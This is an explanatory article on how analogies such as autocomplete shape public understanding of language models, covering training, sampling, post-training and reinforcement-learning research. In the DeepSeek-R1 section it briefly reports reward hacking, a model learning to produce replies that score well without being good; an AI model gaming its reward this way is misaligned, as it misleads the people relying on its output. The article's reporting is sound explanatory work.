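# How analogies such as autocomplete and spreadsheets shape public understanding of large language models

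## How language models learn to predict text, and how analogies work

A large language model is a computer program that produces text piece by piece, each time computing which piece is likely to come next. Companies build chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini around these models. Most users never see how the models work, and the journalists, teachers, judges and companies who explain them usually compare them to something familiar, such as a phone's autocomplete, a parrot, a blurry photograph, a spreadsheet or an assistant. These analogies encourage people to apply what they know about the familiar thing to the model. Deflationary analogies suggest that a model is less than it seems, often with the word "just". Anthropomorphic descriptions attribute human abilities, feelings or intentions to it. People reason from these comparisons when they decide whether to trust an answer, whom to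 blame for a bad one, or what a law should cover.

### One answer, two descriptions

If someone types "The first person to walk on the Moon was" and a chatbot replies "Neil Armstrong", most people would say that an assistant had answered a question. In *Talking About Large Language Models*, Shanahan (2022) argued that the user has really asked which words are most likely to follow that sequence, given the statistics of an enormous body of English text, and that "Neil Armstrong" is a good reply to that question.

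People who think of a language model as an assistant will expect its answer to a question about the Moon landings to be based on knowledge of them. They may also expect it to admit when it doesn't know something, and to remember the conversation next week. Those who think of it as autocomplete will expect plausible wording that may not be true, and are unlikely to think of giving it a tax return or a long piece of code. Some of these expectations are right for some products and wrong for others, and neither analogy helps users tell which ones fit the product they are using.

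Two more of Shanahan's prompts show why the second description is useful. A model continues "Twinkle twinkle" with "little star", and it adds "the Shire" to a sentence about where Frodo Baggins returned after the destruction of the ring. The model performs the same operation in these cases as in the Armstrong example, although a human reader would see Armstrong's walk as a fact about the world, Frodo's return as a fact about a novel, and the little star as hardly a fact at all.

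The assistant picture also has some merit, because hardly anyone chats with a bare model. Shanahan explains that the surrounding software puts hidden text before the user's words, such as a statement that what follows is a conversation with a knowledgeable AI agent, plus a few sample questions and answers. This makes a helpful reply the likely continuation. Jurafsky and Martin (2026) point out at the start of their textbook, *Speech and Language Processing*, that "language model" can mean either an agent that converses and acts or, in the technical sense, a system that predicts the next word from the previous ones.

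### From text to probabilities

Pretraining, the first stage of training, begins with a large amount of text, mostly from the web. Software splits the text into tokens, each a word or a piece of a word. Most English words stay whole because English makes up so much of the training data. Words in other languages are split into smaller pieces. Jurafsky and Martin give the example of a 12-word German title that becomes 27 tokens.

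Nobody has to label text by hand to train a language model to predict it, because the text itself provides both the inputs and the correct answers. Boris the Brave's *Next Token Prediction is a Misleading Term*, a blog post of May 2026, illustrates this with "The cat sat on the mat". The sentence yields the pair "The" and "cat", then "The cat" and "sat", then "The cat sat" and "on". In each pair, the model receives the first part as input, and the second part is the correct answer.

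The steps in between are arithmetic. The program turns each token into a vector, which is a long list of numbers, and combines these vectors with the weights, the learned numbers that determine the model's output. *How models are made*, a set of lecture slides from UT Austin, lists a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, 12,288 numbers per token, and 96 layers of multiplication for GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020. The table of vectors for the vocabulary alone therefore holds about 618 million numbers.

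At the end of the calculation the model has produced a score for every token in its vocabulary. The softmax function turns these scores, here called *u*, into probabilities that add up to 1:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{u_i}}{\sum_j e^{u_j}}$$

Jurafsky and Martin give a toy example with a four-word vocabulary and the opening "So long and thanks for". The scores for the next word are 1.2 for "all", 0.9 for "the", 0.1 for "your" and −0.5 for "that". Softmax converts these scores into probabilities of 0.44, 0.33, 0.15 and 0.08.

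Training also needs a measure of how bad a guess was. The standard one is the cross-entropy loss:

$$L = -\sum_w y_w \log \hat{y}_w$$

Here ŷ is the probability the model gave to token *w*, and *y* is 1 for the token that came next and 0 for every other token. Every term except the correct token's is therefore zero, so the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to that token. If that probability is 0.80, the loss is −ln 0.80 = 0.223 nats (the unit used with natural logarithms). At 0.90 the loss falls to 0.105, and at 0.01 it rises to 4.605, so the loss is largest when the model gives the correct token a probability close to zero.

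An algorithm called backpropagation then calculates how a small change to each weight would alter the loss, and the training software adjusts each weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. The software then moves on one token in the real text, regardless of what the model predicted, and repeats the process. Jurafsky and Martin give the example of Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, which has 405 billion parameters (the weights and a related set of numbers) and was trained on more than 15 trillion tokens. Pretraining produces a base model. Post-training then changes the same weights again to turn the base model into an assistant.

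The loss formula compares the model's output with a text, not with the world, so a web page that names Sydney as the capital of Australia pushes the weights towards "Sydney". Still, a model cannot predict text well from common word patterns alone. Jurafsky and Martin give examples of what a model could learn from predicting the last word of a sentence. "With roses, dahlias, and peonies, I was surrounded by flowers" contains a fact about categories, "The square root of 4 is 2" contains some arithmetic, and a sentence that names Virginia Woolf as the author of *A Room of One's Own* contains some literary history. From many sentences like "The professor said that he", a model could also learn to associate professors with men.

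Whether what a model learns counts as knowledge depends partly on how the word is used. Jurafsky and Martin use it freely. Shanahan accepts that a model "encodes" or "contains" knowledge, as an encyclopedia does, but denies that a bare model knows anything. In Shanahan's view, a bare model deals only with how likely "Burundi" is to follow "The country to the south of Rwanda is", which is different from the fact that Burundi lies south of Rwanda. This distinction doesn't show how often a model's answers will be right, because a poor model and an excellent one can have the same training objective.

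### What a phone keyboard does

The autocomplete that many people have in mind works by counting. Chen, Suresh and colleagues (2019), in *Federated Learning of N-gram Language Models*, describe the kind of model that typically powered phone keyboards at the time. An n-gram is a sequence of *n* words, and an n-gram model estimates the next word from the last *n* − 1 words alone:

$$p(x_m \mid x_{m-1}, \ldots, x_1) = p(x_m \mid x_{m-1}, \ldots, x_{m-n+1})$$

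An n-gram model estimates how likely "York" is after "New" by counting how often "York" comes next in sentences that contain "New", and it stores the result in a table. If the table has no entry for a sequence of words, the model uses a shorter sequence.

If someone types "I grew up in Lisbon and moved here last year, so I still dream in", a model with *n* = 3 predicts the next word from "dream in" alone, so Lisbon has no effect on the suggestion. Longer sequences would help in principle, but the table quickly becomes impossible to fill. A vocabulary of 64,000 words allows about 262 trillion different three-word sequences, nearly all of which no one will ever have typed. The keyboard models of Chen and colleagues held at most 1.5 million n-grams. Such models typically had to fit into ten megabytes, and the keyboard had to show a response to each key press within about 20 milliseconds.

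A transformer, the most widely used design for large language models, computes each prediction from the whole context instead of looking it up in such a table. Jurafsky and Martin say this context can run to tens or hundreds of thousands of words, or more, so a mention of Lisbon many pages back can affect the next word. Training works across the same distances because, as Boris the Brave points out, each token takes part in predicting many later ones. Training therefore favours calculations that help with later words as well as the next one.

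Phone keyboards have also adopted neural language models. With iOS 17, Apple (2023) gave iPhone autocorrect a transformer language model. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Neural Search Space in Gboard Decoder*, replaced the n-gram table in Google's keyboard with a small neural network of 6.4 million parameters. They trained it to minimise the cross-entropy of the next word, the same kind of objective that developers use to pretrain a chatbot's model. In live tests with millions of users, the new network reduced the share of words that people had to change by a relative 0.26 to 1.19 per cent, depending on the language. These reductions look small, but Zhang and colleagues count anything above 0.1 per cent as significant for a product that has been tuned for a decade.

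"Autocomplete" now refers to several kinds of system, and the newer ones have more in common with large language models than the older tables of counts did. They are still much smaller. Llama 3.1 405B has about 63,000 times as many parameters as the network in Google's keyboard. They also do a different job. Without correction, people typing on a small screen get 8 to 9 per cent of letters wrong, so a keyboard considers both how probable each word is and where the finger landed. A chatbot's model has no touch positions to interpret and has to produce the entire reply.

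### A distribution and a single answer

The software has to choose a token from the model's list of probabilities. The simplest rule, greedy decoding, always takes the most probable one. It gives the same text every time for the same model and context, and Jurafsky and Martin note that this text tends to be generic and repetitive. The alternative is sampling, in which the software draws a token at random according to the probabilities, adds it to the context, and runs the model again.

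In the toy example, sampling will produce "all" about 44 times in 100 and "that" about 8 times. The probabilities of successive tokens multiply. If "all" has a probability of 0.44, and "the" has a probability of 0.77 after "all", then "all the" has a probability of about 0.34. Most users may therefore not get even the most likely opening of a reply.

Drawing strictly by the probabilities has a drawback of its own. Each odd token is rare, but there are so many of them that together they turn up often enough to spoil a text. Developers therefore usually adjust the distribution before drawing from it, most often with a setting that they call temperature. The software divides every score by a number τ before applying softmax:

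$$p = \mathrm{softmax}(u / \tau)$$

Changing τ does not alter the model's weights. At τ = 1 the probabilities also stay the same, with "all" at 0.44. The probability of "all" rises to 0.59 at τ = 0.5 and to 0.95 at τ = 0.1, which is close to greedy decoding. At τ = 10 the four words have nearly equal probabilities, between 0.23 and 0.27.

Two people who ask the same chatbot the same question may therefore get different answers, even if no one has changed the model. For the same reason, a screenshot of one absurd reply shows that the system can produce such a reply under some settings, but is weak evidence of how often that happens. Measuring the frequency requires asking the question many times and reporting the settings along with the results.

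### How analogies carry conclusions over

An analogy connects a familiar source with an unfamiliar target. *Analogy* (Gentner, 2025), an encyclopedia entry by one of the psychologists who developed the theory, describes the two as matching in their relations, though they may look nothing alike. For example, people often reason about electric current by comparing it to water in a pipe, although water and electricity otherwise have little in common. Pressure drives water through a pipe as voltage drives current through a wire, and a narrow pipe restricts the flow as a resistor does.

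Once people have lined up the relations that match, they add to their picture of the target whatever else belongs to the same system in the source. Gentner calls these additions candidate inferences because nothing guarantees that they are true. Someone who compares electricity to water in pipes may correctly conclude that a second wire alongside the first lets more current through, but may also wrongly conclude that a cut wire will spill electricity onto the floor. People should then check whether the inference fits the structure of the comparison and whether it contradicts what they already know about the target.

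Autocomplete is a useful analogy for a language model because both take earlier words and rank possible next words. But the analogy also leads people to assume that a language model works from only the last few words, offers stock phrases, and can't be trusted with an argument. The first assumption is false for current models, as the length of their context shows, and the others need separate evidence. Checking these assumptions requires knowledge of language models, which people who need the analogy usually lack. An electrician who hears electricity compared to water knows that it won't spill from a cut wire, but a newcomer to language models doesn't have the knowledge to notice a similar mistake.

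Several experiments suggest that people draw inferences from analogies without noticing. In *Representational change and analogy*, Blanchette and Dunbar (2002) had participants read about a target, gave some of them an analogous source to read, and later tested which sentences they recognised. Those who had read the source mistook inferences from the analogy for statements they had read about the target. This happened after various delays, and also when the target was unfamiliar. Day and Gentner (2007) found that readers used an earlier, structurally similar example to understand a later one, but reported being unaware of doing so. Reading times suggested that they made the inferences while reading, before any test could have prompted them.

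Disliking an analogy's conclusion does not seem to do much to stop people from absorbing its inferences. *Resistance is Futile* (Perrott, Gentner and Bodenhausen, 2005) used an analogy between gay people and left-handers. Participants with more positive attitudes towards gay people found the analogy sounder, but prior attitudes did not affect whether participants misremembered its inferences as something they had read. This evidence comes from short written passages on subjects other than AI, and an error on a recognition test falls well short of a settled belief. Still, the evidence makes it plausible that "it's just autocomplete" can leave people with specific beliefs about a chatbot that the speaker never stated.

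Surface resemblance also affects which source comes to mind. Gentner describes an experiment by Trench and Minervino in which people had to build a persuasive analogy for a new situation and could draw on films they had seen. 70 per cent used the film when the situation resembled it on the surface, compared with 30 per cent when only the underlying relations matched. A chatbot's surface features are a text box, words that appear one after another, and polite sentences in the first person. These would make people more likely to compare it to phone keyboards, search engines and human correspondents, however well or badly those match how it works.

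### From comparison to folk theory

Shanahan observes that saying "My phone thinks we're in the car park" misleads nobody, because nobody takes such phrases seriously enough to ask a watch to get the time right next time. It is harder to keep this kind of shorthand separate from belief with language models, because they answer when people talk to them.

In *Six misconceptions about large language models* (*PNAS Nexus*), Lin (2026) describes how a limited comparison becomes a folk theory, an informal explanation of how a system works that guides how people judge and use it. The comparison first describes one real feature of the system. Others repeat the phrase without the argument around it, and people come to treat that feature as a description of the whole system. "Stochastic parrots" began in a 2021 paper by Bender, Gebru and colleagues as shorthand for a broad critique of large models,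 which also covered the origin of their training data and the harms of synthetic text. Ted Chiang's "blurry JPEG of the web" was an analogy about compression. People now use both phrases as general verdicts on what these systems are. Lin adds that "folk" refers to the style of explanation, so an engineer can hold a folk theory alongside a technical account.

*"It's a Fair Game", or Is It?* (2023) reports several such theories from interviews with users. Four participants treated ChatGPT more or less as magic, where a message goes in and an answer comes out. Others saw a "super searcher" with separate parts that interpret the question, gather information and assemble a reply, often with fixed rules or human helpers involved. A third group, all with technical backgrounds, understood that a single trained model generates the response. The super searcher theory is wrong about a model on its own,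 but it describes fairly well a chatbot that searches the web and summarises what it finds. A folk theory can therefore become more accurate because the product has changed, even if the person who holds it has learned nothing.

*The Siren Song of LLMs* (2025) examined how users respond to manipulative chatbot replies and found that their theories of how the system works influenced whom they held responsible. Some participants took flattery or an air of authority as the system's attempt to persuade them, and so attributed intentions to it. Others insisted that it was merely predicting text. Neither explanation leads directly to the company that trained the model and chose its settings.

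### Lin's four distinctions

Lin proposes testing such claims, including those in publishers' rules on AI, against four distinctions. A claim counts as a misconception if it treats the two sides of a distinction as the same and so can lead readers to a false conclusion.

The training objective does not fully describe a deployed system, which combines a post-trained model with instructions, tools, memory and filters. The surrounding software can treat part of the model's output as a command, run a database query, and add the result to the context for the next prediction. The model still predicts one token at a time, but the system as a whole can look up information and act on it. Lin's main example is GeneGPT, which connects a language model to the databases of the US National Center for Biotechnology Information. It scored 0.83 on a genomics test on which models without such tools scored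 between 0.00 and 0.44. Because that range covers several models, the gap does not measure exactly how much the tools helped. The same article includes a cleaner comparison, in which GPT-4's accuracy on FreshQA, a test of up-to-date factual knowledge, rose by between 32.6 and 49.0 per cent when researchers gave it search results.

Describing language models as "the average of the internet" confuses the learned distribution with a particular sample. A model learns probabilities for the possible continuations of a given context, including rare ones, and has no single average answer. Lin attributes bland output mostly to product choices such as low temperature, uniform instructions and post-training that favours safe phrasing. On this account, the blandness is real but not mathematically inevitable. Lin also cites research in which stories written with a model's help were individually more creative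 but more similar to one another.

"Memory" can refer to three kinds of storage. Parametric memory is what the weights retain of the training data, in compressed and lossy form. Contextual memory is the text the model is currently processing, including the conversation so far. External memory consists of logs, user profiles and documents that the product keeps outside the model and can insert into the context later. If a user mentions a nut allergy, the remark stays in the context for the rest of the conversation but doesn't change the weights. If the chatbot brings it up a month later, the product probably saved a note. "It learns from everything I tell it" and "it remembers nothing" are therefore both inaccurate, and a person who worries about privacy needs to know which kind of storage holds the information and what the company does with it.

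A language model can answer questions about this morning's trains if this morning's timetable is in its context. Teaching material can blur this point. According to the UT Austin slides, prompts, context and tools change what a model does, "never what it knows". This is correct for parametric memory, the information stored in the model's weights, but it leaves out the information in the model's context.

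The last distinction is between competence at tasks and agency, meaning beliefs, desires and intentions. People who anthropomorphize a system infer a mind from its fluent, capable output, while those who take a deflationary view infer that it has no real ability because it lacks a human-like mind. Lin recommends asking which tasks a system performs reliably, and separately what kind of agency the speaker is attributing to it. Lin is less neutral than this advice, asserting that current systems have no human-like understanding, unified beliefs or consciousness, but ends by leaving open whether they genuinely understand or have agency. The distinction holds either way, since one can measure how often a system finds the bug in a program without deciding what, if anything, it believes.

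## How post-training changes a text predictor

Few people use a base model, because companies train their models further before putting them into products. Giving a base model and an assistant the same prompt shows what this later training changes. For *When "technically true" becomes "actually misleading"* (The Argument, 2026), the journalist Kelsey Piper typed "who was the president in 1880" into GPT-2, a base model from 2019. GPT-2 continued the text as if it came from the middle of a history book, with an invented politician who was "the first president ever to resign under fire" and who entered Congress in 1887. When Piper added "answer in iambic pentameter", GPT-2 produced a story about a Mrs Taylor who had buried the question among some old documents. Claude, an assistant, responded to the same prompt with a poem whose first line names Rutherford B. Hayes, who was president that year.

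GPT-2 is also far smaller than Claude, so these transcripts don't show how much of the difference comes from post-training. The University of New Mexico's *How language models are trained* (2026) compares two versions of Ministral 3 8B, a model the French company Mistral released in December 2025. Given "List three causes of World War I", the base version produced what looks like a page from a homework-help site, with user numbers, timestamps five minutes apart and an invitation to add an answer, but no causes. The post-trained "instruct" version treats its prompts as requests and lays out its replies with headings and numbered lists.

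Some of the difference between the base and instruct versions may come from the prompt format rather than the weights. The instruct version received each prompt inside a chat template, a set of markers that show where the user's message ends and the reply should begin, while the base version received the prompt text alone.

### Learning from demonstrations

Post-training usually starts with supervised fine-tuning. People write good replies to a range of prompts, and the training software adjusts the model's weights to make those replies more probable. The procedure is much the same as in pretraining, but it uses these replies instead of web text.

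*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu et al., 2022) describes how OpenAI post-trained GPT-3. The company hired 40 contractors after a screening test to write demonstrations of the desired replies, and fine-tuned the model on about 13,000 prompts with these demonstrations. At first the contractors also had to write the prompts, because GPT-3's users rarely typed instructions into it.

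A fine-tuned model still predicts text using the same arithmetic, but it now predicts a contractor's reply to a request. That is already quite different from predicting how a web page continues.

### Learning from preferences

Demonstrations show the model what a good reply looks like, but not which of two acceptable replies is better. Developers add this information with reinforcement learning from human feedback. OpenAI's contractors ranked several replies to each of about 33,000 prompts from best to worst. Ouyang and colleagues used these rankings to train a second network, the reward model, which takes a prompt and a reply and returns a number that predicts how much people would like the reply.

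The language model then generated replies to another 31,000 prompts, and the reward model scored them. An algorithm called PPO adjusted the language model's weights to make high-scoring replies more likely. Nobody wrote or labelled anything during this step. There was also no correct next token to predict, because the model had generated the reply itself and the score applied to the whole reply.

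When both models had 175 billion parameters, the contractors preferred the resulting model, InstructGPT, to GPT-3 in 85 per cent of comparisons. They even preferred a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to the full GPT-3. When the researchers put a few examples into GPT-3's prompt, the preference for the large InstructGPT fell to 71 per cent, so a better prompt closed part of the gap. On tasks such as summarising, where a reply should contain only what is in the source, InstructGPT made up information 21 per cent of the time, compared with 41 per cent for GPT-3. It showed no significant improvement on two tests of social bias, and it scored worse than GPT-3 on several standard language tests until the researchers mixed some pretraining updates back in.

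A reward model learns the preferences of particular people. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge that theirs mostly reflected those of their contractors and researchers. A University of New Mexico paper adds that if raters like confident replies better than hedged ones, training will push the model towards confidence even where a hedge would be more accurate.

### Learning from answers that a program can check

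For mathematics and code, developers can often replace the reward model with a program that checks the final answer or runs a set of tests. Researchers call this reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to the method, notes that appealing wording can raise the score a reward model gives but doesn't affect whether tests pass.

The Chinese company DeepSeek gave the best-known demonstration in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). It started from a base model and, for a version called R1-Zero, skipped the human demonstrations altogether. The model wrote 16 answers to each question. An answer earned a reward for being correct and another for putting the reasoning and the result between the right tags. The software then compared each answer's reward *r* with the rest of its group:

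$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r)}{\mathrm{std}(r)}$$

Answers with a positive *A* become more probable and those with a negative *A* less so. Suppose the reward counts only correctness, with 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and 4 of the 16 answers are right. Each right answer gets about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. If only one is right, it gets +3.87, so a rare success has a large effect. If all 16 are wrong, every reward equals the mean and the model learns nothing from the question. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) identifies this as a basic weakness of the standard method, because the model gets no signal from the questions that most need a new approach.

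R1-Zero's accuracy on the 2024 AIME, an American school mathematics competition, rose from 15.6 to 77.9 per cent during training, and reached 86.7 per cent when the researchers combined several answers to each problem. The model's answers also grew much longer, and the word "wait" suddenly became more common in passages where it reviewed its own working. No one had written such passages as examples for this stage of training.

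Automatic checks reward only the qualities they test, and R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and sometimes switched between English and Chinese. For the finished R1, DeepSeek therefore added thousands of demonstrations, a reward for keeping to one language, and reward models for helpfulness and safety. It trained the helpfulness model on 66,000 pairs of replies judged by an earlier DeepSeek model, not directly by people. DeepSeek used these preference rewards only in the last 400 of 1,700 steps of the final stage, because it found that longer use could lead to reward hacking, in which a model learns to produce replies that score well without being good. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical review, likewise treats checkable rewards and preference rewards as complementary. Checkable rewards are less noisy but often rare, and many tasks have no answer that a program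 could check.

### What a reward does to the probabilities

Training on reward alone could pull a model a long way from ordinary language, so developers often add a penalty for drifting from a reference model, typically the model as it was before this stage. The aim is then to find the probabilities π that maximise

$$\mathbb{E}[r(x,y)] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(y \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\big)$$

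Here *x* is the prompt, *y* is a complete reply and *r* is its reward. The KL divergence measures how far the new probabilities are from those of the reference model, and β sets the strength of the penalty. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, give the derivation of the best solution:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

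The term *Z* only makes the probabilities add up to 1. Dividing the objective by −β and rearranging it gives the KL divergence between π and π*, plus a term that doesn't depend on π. A KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are identical, so the best choice of π is π*.

The new probability is proportional to the old probability times exp(reward/β). Suppose a prompt has two possible replies, one with an old probability of 0.9 and a reward of 0, and the other with an old probability of 0.1 and a reward of 3. The first reply's weight stays at 0.9 for any penalty strength β, because exp(0) is 1.

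| β | Weight of the second reply | New probability of the second reply |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.1 × e¹ ≈ 0.27 | 0.23 |
| 1 | 0.1 × e³ ≈ 2.01 | 0.69 |
| 0.5 | 0.1 × e⁶ ≈ 40.3 | 0.98 |

The original 0.1 was an estimate of how often text like this prompt continues with the second reply. The 0.69 combines that estimate with a score, so it is no longer an estimate of anything in the corpus, and nobody could obtain it by counting or by modelling web pages more accurately. Someone who says that a chatbot produces whatever would most likely come next on the internet is describing the reference model.

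Because the formula multiplies the old probability, no reward can raise the probability of a reply that starts at zero. Softmax never gives any token a probability of exactly zero, so in practice the problem is extremely rare replies. With β at 0.1, a reply with a one-in-a-million chance and a reward of 3 would end up with nearly all the probability if every other reply had a reward of 0. But the model has to produce the reply before anything can score it. R1-Zero's training went through its questions about 1.6 times, with 16 answers per question each time, so a reply that rare would almost certainly never have appeared.

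In practice, training departs from the formula in ways that loosen this limit. DeepSeek replaced the reference model with the latest version every 400 steps, so the changes could build up. In the example, two full rounds at β = 1 have the same effect as one round at β = 0.5. Some later methods drop the penalty entirely. The model also uses the same weights for every reply, so rewarding it for solving one problem can make a good approach more likely on another problem it has never solved.

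### A few tokens, a large effect

Researchers disagree about how much post-training adds to what a base model has already learned. In *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*, Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023) took replies from chat versions of Llama 2 and similar models and checked how the corresponding base model ranked each token. On average across 1,000 prompts, the chat model's token was the base model's first choice at 77.7 per cent of positions and among its first three at 92.2 per cent. The tokens whose ranking changed most were largely stylistic or cautionary, such as "Thank", "However" and "cannot". In one reply, the base model also ranked the key word, "Chihuahua", first.

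Lin and colleagues concluded that this kind of tuning mainly teaches a model the style of an assistant. They got similar behaviour without changing the weights, by giving base models a system prompt and three carefully written example replies. On their own set of 1,000 instructions, the prompted models matched or beat the tuned versions of two strong models.

These percentages make the base model look more like an assistant than it is, because at every position it received the tuned model's reply up to that point. At 77.7 per cent agreement, the base model would have ranked a different token first at about 45 positions in a 200-token reply, and a different token at any of them could have led to a different reply. The models also predate the widespread use of training on checkable answers.

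Results like these may lead people to picture post-training as a filter over an unchanged core. In the *PNAS Nexus* article on misconceptions, Lin argues against this picture because fine-tuning changes the same weights that hold the model's knowledge and skills. DeepSeek-R1 is censored both by separate filters and through its weights. The filters in DeepSeek's app cut off or overwrite replies about subjects such as the 1989 Tiananmen protests. People who run the published weights elsewhere avoid these filters, but the weights also produce refusals, which outside groups reduced only by further training or editing the model.

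Training on checkable answers also changes few tokens. In *Sparse but Critical* (2026), the Qwen Pilot Team at Alibaba compared a 32-billion-parameter base model with two versions trained this way. The token probabilities were almost the same at more than 83 per cent of positions for one version and more than 98 per cent for the other. Ordinary supervised fine-tuning changed the probabilities at many more positions. Where the trained models' most likely token differed from the base model's, it was usually among the base model's top three.

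The team then tested whether these few tokens mattered. It let the base model write and substituted the trained model's choice wherever the two differed sharply. Replacing 7.8 per cent of tokens raised accuracy on the 2024 AIME from about 8 to over 44 per cent, matching the trained model. Replacing about 10 per cent of the trained model's tokens with the base model's choices lowered its accuracy to about 8 per cent. Most of the substituted words looked reasonable to a human reader.

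Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, repeated the test with a smaller model on 120 AIME problems. Reinforcement learning had raised its accuracy from 10.0 to 19.3 per cent. Using the trained model's choice of token at about 4 per cent of positions recovered 90.5 per cent of that gain, and forcing the base model to begin with "Alright" recovered 35 per cent. They also tested whether reinforcement learning only makes the base model favour its most probable answers more strongly, by producing that effect directly. This helped on an easier set of problems, but on the AIME it was no better than always taking the most probable token. The trained model made some choices that the base model would not have made, however strongly it favoured its most probable answers.

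The share of changed tokens is a poor measure of the effect of training, because each token becomes part of the context for everything after it. Replies with 4 per cent borrowed tokens were nearly twice as long as the base model's.

### New abilities or better odds

A base model that fails once might succeed on the fiftieth try. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, used this to test whether reinforcement learning adds abilities or only makes existing ones more reliable. Their measure, pass@k, counts a problem as solved if at least one of *k* attempts is right. If a single attempt succeeds with probability *p*, then

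$$\mathrm{pass@}k = 1 - (1-p)^k$$

A model with a 2 per cent chance of solving a problem will usually fail if asked once, but has about a 92 per cent chance of solving it at least once in 128 attempts.

With a single attempt, the trained models did better than the base models on tasks in mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. As the number of attempts rose into the tens or hundreds, the base models overtook them. On one mathematics benchmark, a base model with 32 billion parameters solved about 9 per cent more problems than its trained version at 128 attempts. In another experiment, the single-attempt score rose from 26.1 to 42.5 per cent during training, while the score for 256 attempts fell. Yue and colleagues concluded that the training makes good solutions more likely but doesn't create new ones. By contrast, distillation, which trains a small model on reasoning written by a stronger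 one, widened the range of problems the small model could solve.

Lucky guesses could explain some of the base models' late successes, so the researchers read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest problems. The base model had produced at least one sound solution for 24 of 25 such questions in a set of school mathematics problems. Guessing is also unlikely to explain the programming results, because an answer has to pass every test.

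Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, accept that scores over many attempts fall but dispute what this means. If a model solves a problem once in eight tries during training, its estimated chance of solving it in 256 tries is practically 100 per cent. More training on that problem can't improve the 256-attempt score but keeps narrowing the range of solutions the model produces. In their run, increasing training from 5 to 20 passes through the data raised the single-attempt score only from 37.3 to 37.7 per cent, while the 256-attempt score fell from 75.2 to 70.6 per cent.

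The overall decline could therefore hide some real gains. Chen and colleagues found that some problems the base model had failed in all 256 attempts became solvable early in training, though more problems went from solvable to unsolved. When they trained only on problems that the model had not yet solved in its eight tries, the 256-attempt score on difficult benchmarks rose above the base model's. This is the strongest evidence against reading Yue and colleagues' result as a fixed limit, because the experiment changed the training and not just the measurement. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) also reports 13 features inside a model that had no measurable role in reasoning early in training and a significant one by the end, although a feature that was inactive at first may still have existed in some form.

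Yang (2026), in *What Outcome RL Buys*, examined 20 published models and found little sign of new abilities. All 20 started from models that already wrote out long reasoning. Yang divided each gain into three parts: finishing within the length limit, answering correctly more often once finished, and solving problems that the starting model got wrong in all eight attempts. With tight limits, finishing accounted for 82 per cent of the change, and the starting models closed most of that gap when they had more room to write. In the 16 cases where the starting model already had enough room, accuracy on finished physics answers rose every time, by an average of about 3 percentage points. Newly solved problems added at most 2.1 points on any of the four test sets. Yang checked 144 physics problems that only the trained models had solved, and 3.5 per cent of those wins held up.

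*How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training* (2026) cites the ProRL project as the main counterexample because it reported that much longer training let a model solve some problems it previously could not. Yang's sample includes a later version of that model, ProRL v2. On physics problems, at the length limit used in its training, ProRL v2's entire gain came from finishing more of its answers.

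The disagreement is partly about what it means for an ability to be "already there". Yue and colleagues note that, with an astronomical number of attempts, even tokens picked at random would eventually spell out a correct proof. The claim is therefore meaningful only with a limit on the number of attempts, and limits of 8, 256 and a million can give different answers. A person who asks a chatbot once gets one attempt, and often can't tell which of 256 answers is right. For that person, a rise from 15.6 to 77.9 per cent is a very large improvement, even if the base model could have produced every solution given enough attempts.

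In these experiments, most of the measured gain seems to come from making good solutions much more likely, and a smaller part from solutions that the starting model practically never produced. Most of the models tested were open and had 32 billion parameters or fewer. It is uncertain how far the result extends to the largest commercial models, which go through much more reinforcement learning.

### Acting on the results

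After the software around a model runs a command and adds the result to the context, the model may respond with another command. An assistant that runs searches or programs repeats this cycle until the model writes a final reply or the software stops it.

Piper gives an everyday example from using Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, to modify a video game. Piper told Claude Code that the game had crashed and that a screenshot of the error was on the desktop. Claude Code found the newest screenshot, read the error message, explained the fault and changed the code, and the game then ran. The screenshot's contents could not have come from the weights or from Piper's message. They entered the context when Claude Code opened the file.

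Such systems can do well on specialist work. Lin cites PaperQA2, an agent that finds and reads scientific papers. It reached 85.2 per cent precision on questions about the literature, while PhD-level experts scored 73.8 per cent with full internet access and up to a week for each set of questions. This compares a whole system with people, so it doesn't show how much the loop contributed.

Developers can also apply reinforcement learning to the loop, so that the score depends on the answer the model reaches after several searches. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards for Small Search Agents* (2026) did this with a model of 0.8 billion parameters. Before training, the model gave exactly the right answer to an average of 9.2 per cent of questions across seven benchmarks. After training on one set of questions, it averaged between 27.1 and 30.7 per cent, depending on the reward, although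 six of the seven benchmarks were not used in training. Rewarding only exact matches produced the lowest average, and partial credit for nearly correct answers worked better. The researchers suspect that partial credit helps because rewards then vary more within each group of attempts, but they tested a single small model and did not establish the cause.

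## The comparison with autocomplete

Someone who calls a chatbot "just autocomplete" is right that it produces text one token at a time, as GPT-2 did and the newest reasoning models and agents still do. But people usually also conclude that the chatbot can't think or do much damage, and those conclusions need separate evidence.

### From predictive text to a put-down

*They Are Brilliant Plagiarists*, a 2025 review essay, traces today's models back to a 1950 experiment. Claude Shannon, the creator of information theory, suspected that people unconsciously know the statistics of their language. He tested this by having his wife, Betty, guess a text letter by letter.

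Journalists were comparing language models to predictive text well before ChatGPT. Language Log's *Danger* quotes John Seabrook's October 2019 *New Yorker* article, subtitled "Where will predictive text take us?" The article printed GPT-2's continuation at the end of every section. Seabrook describes looking at his thumb on the Tab key and wondering whether the computer had become his co-writer, an experience he found uncanny rather than trivial. The comparison with predictive text was fair, since GPT-2 was a base model.

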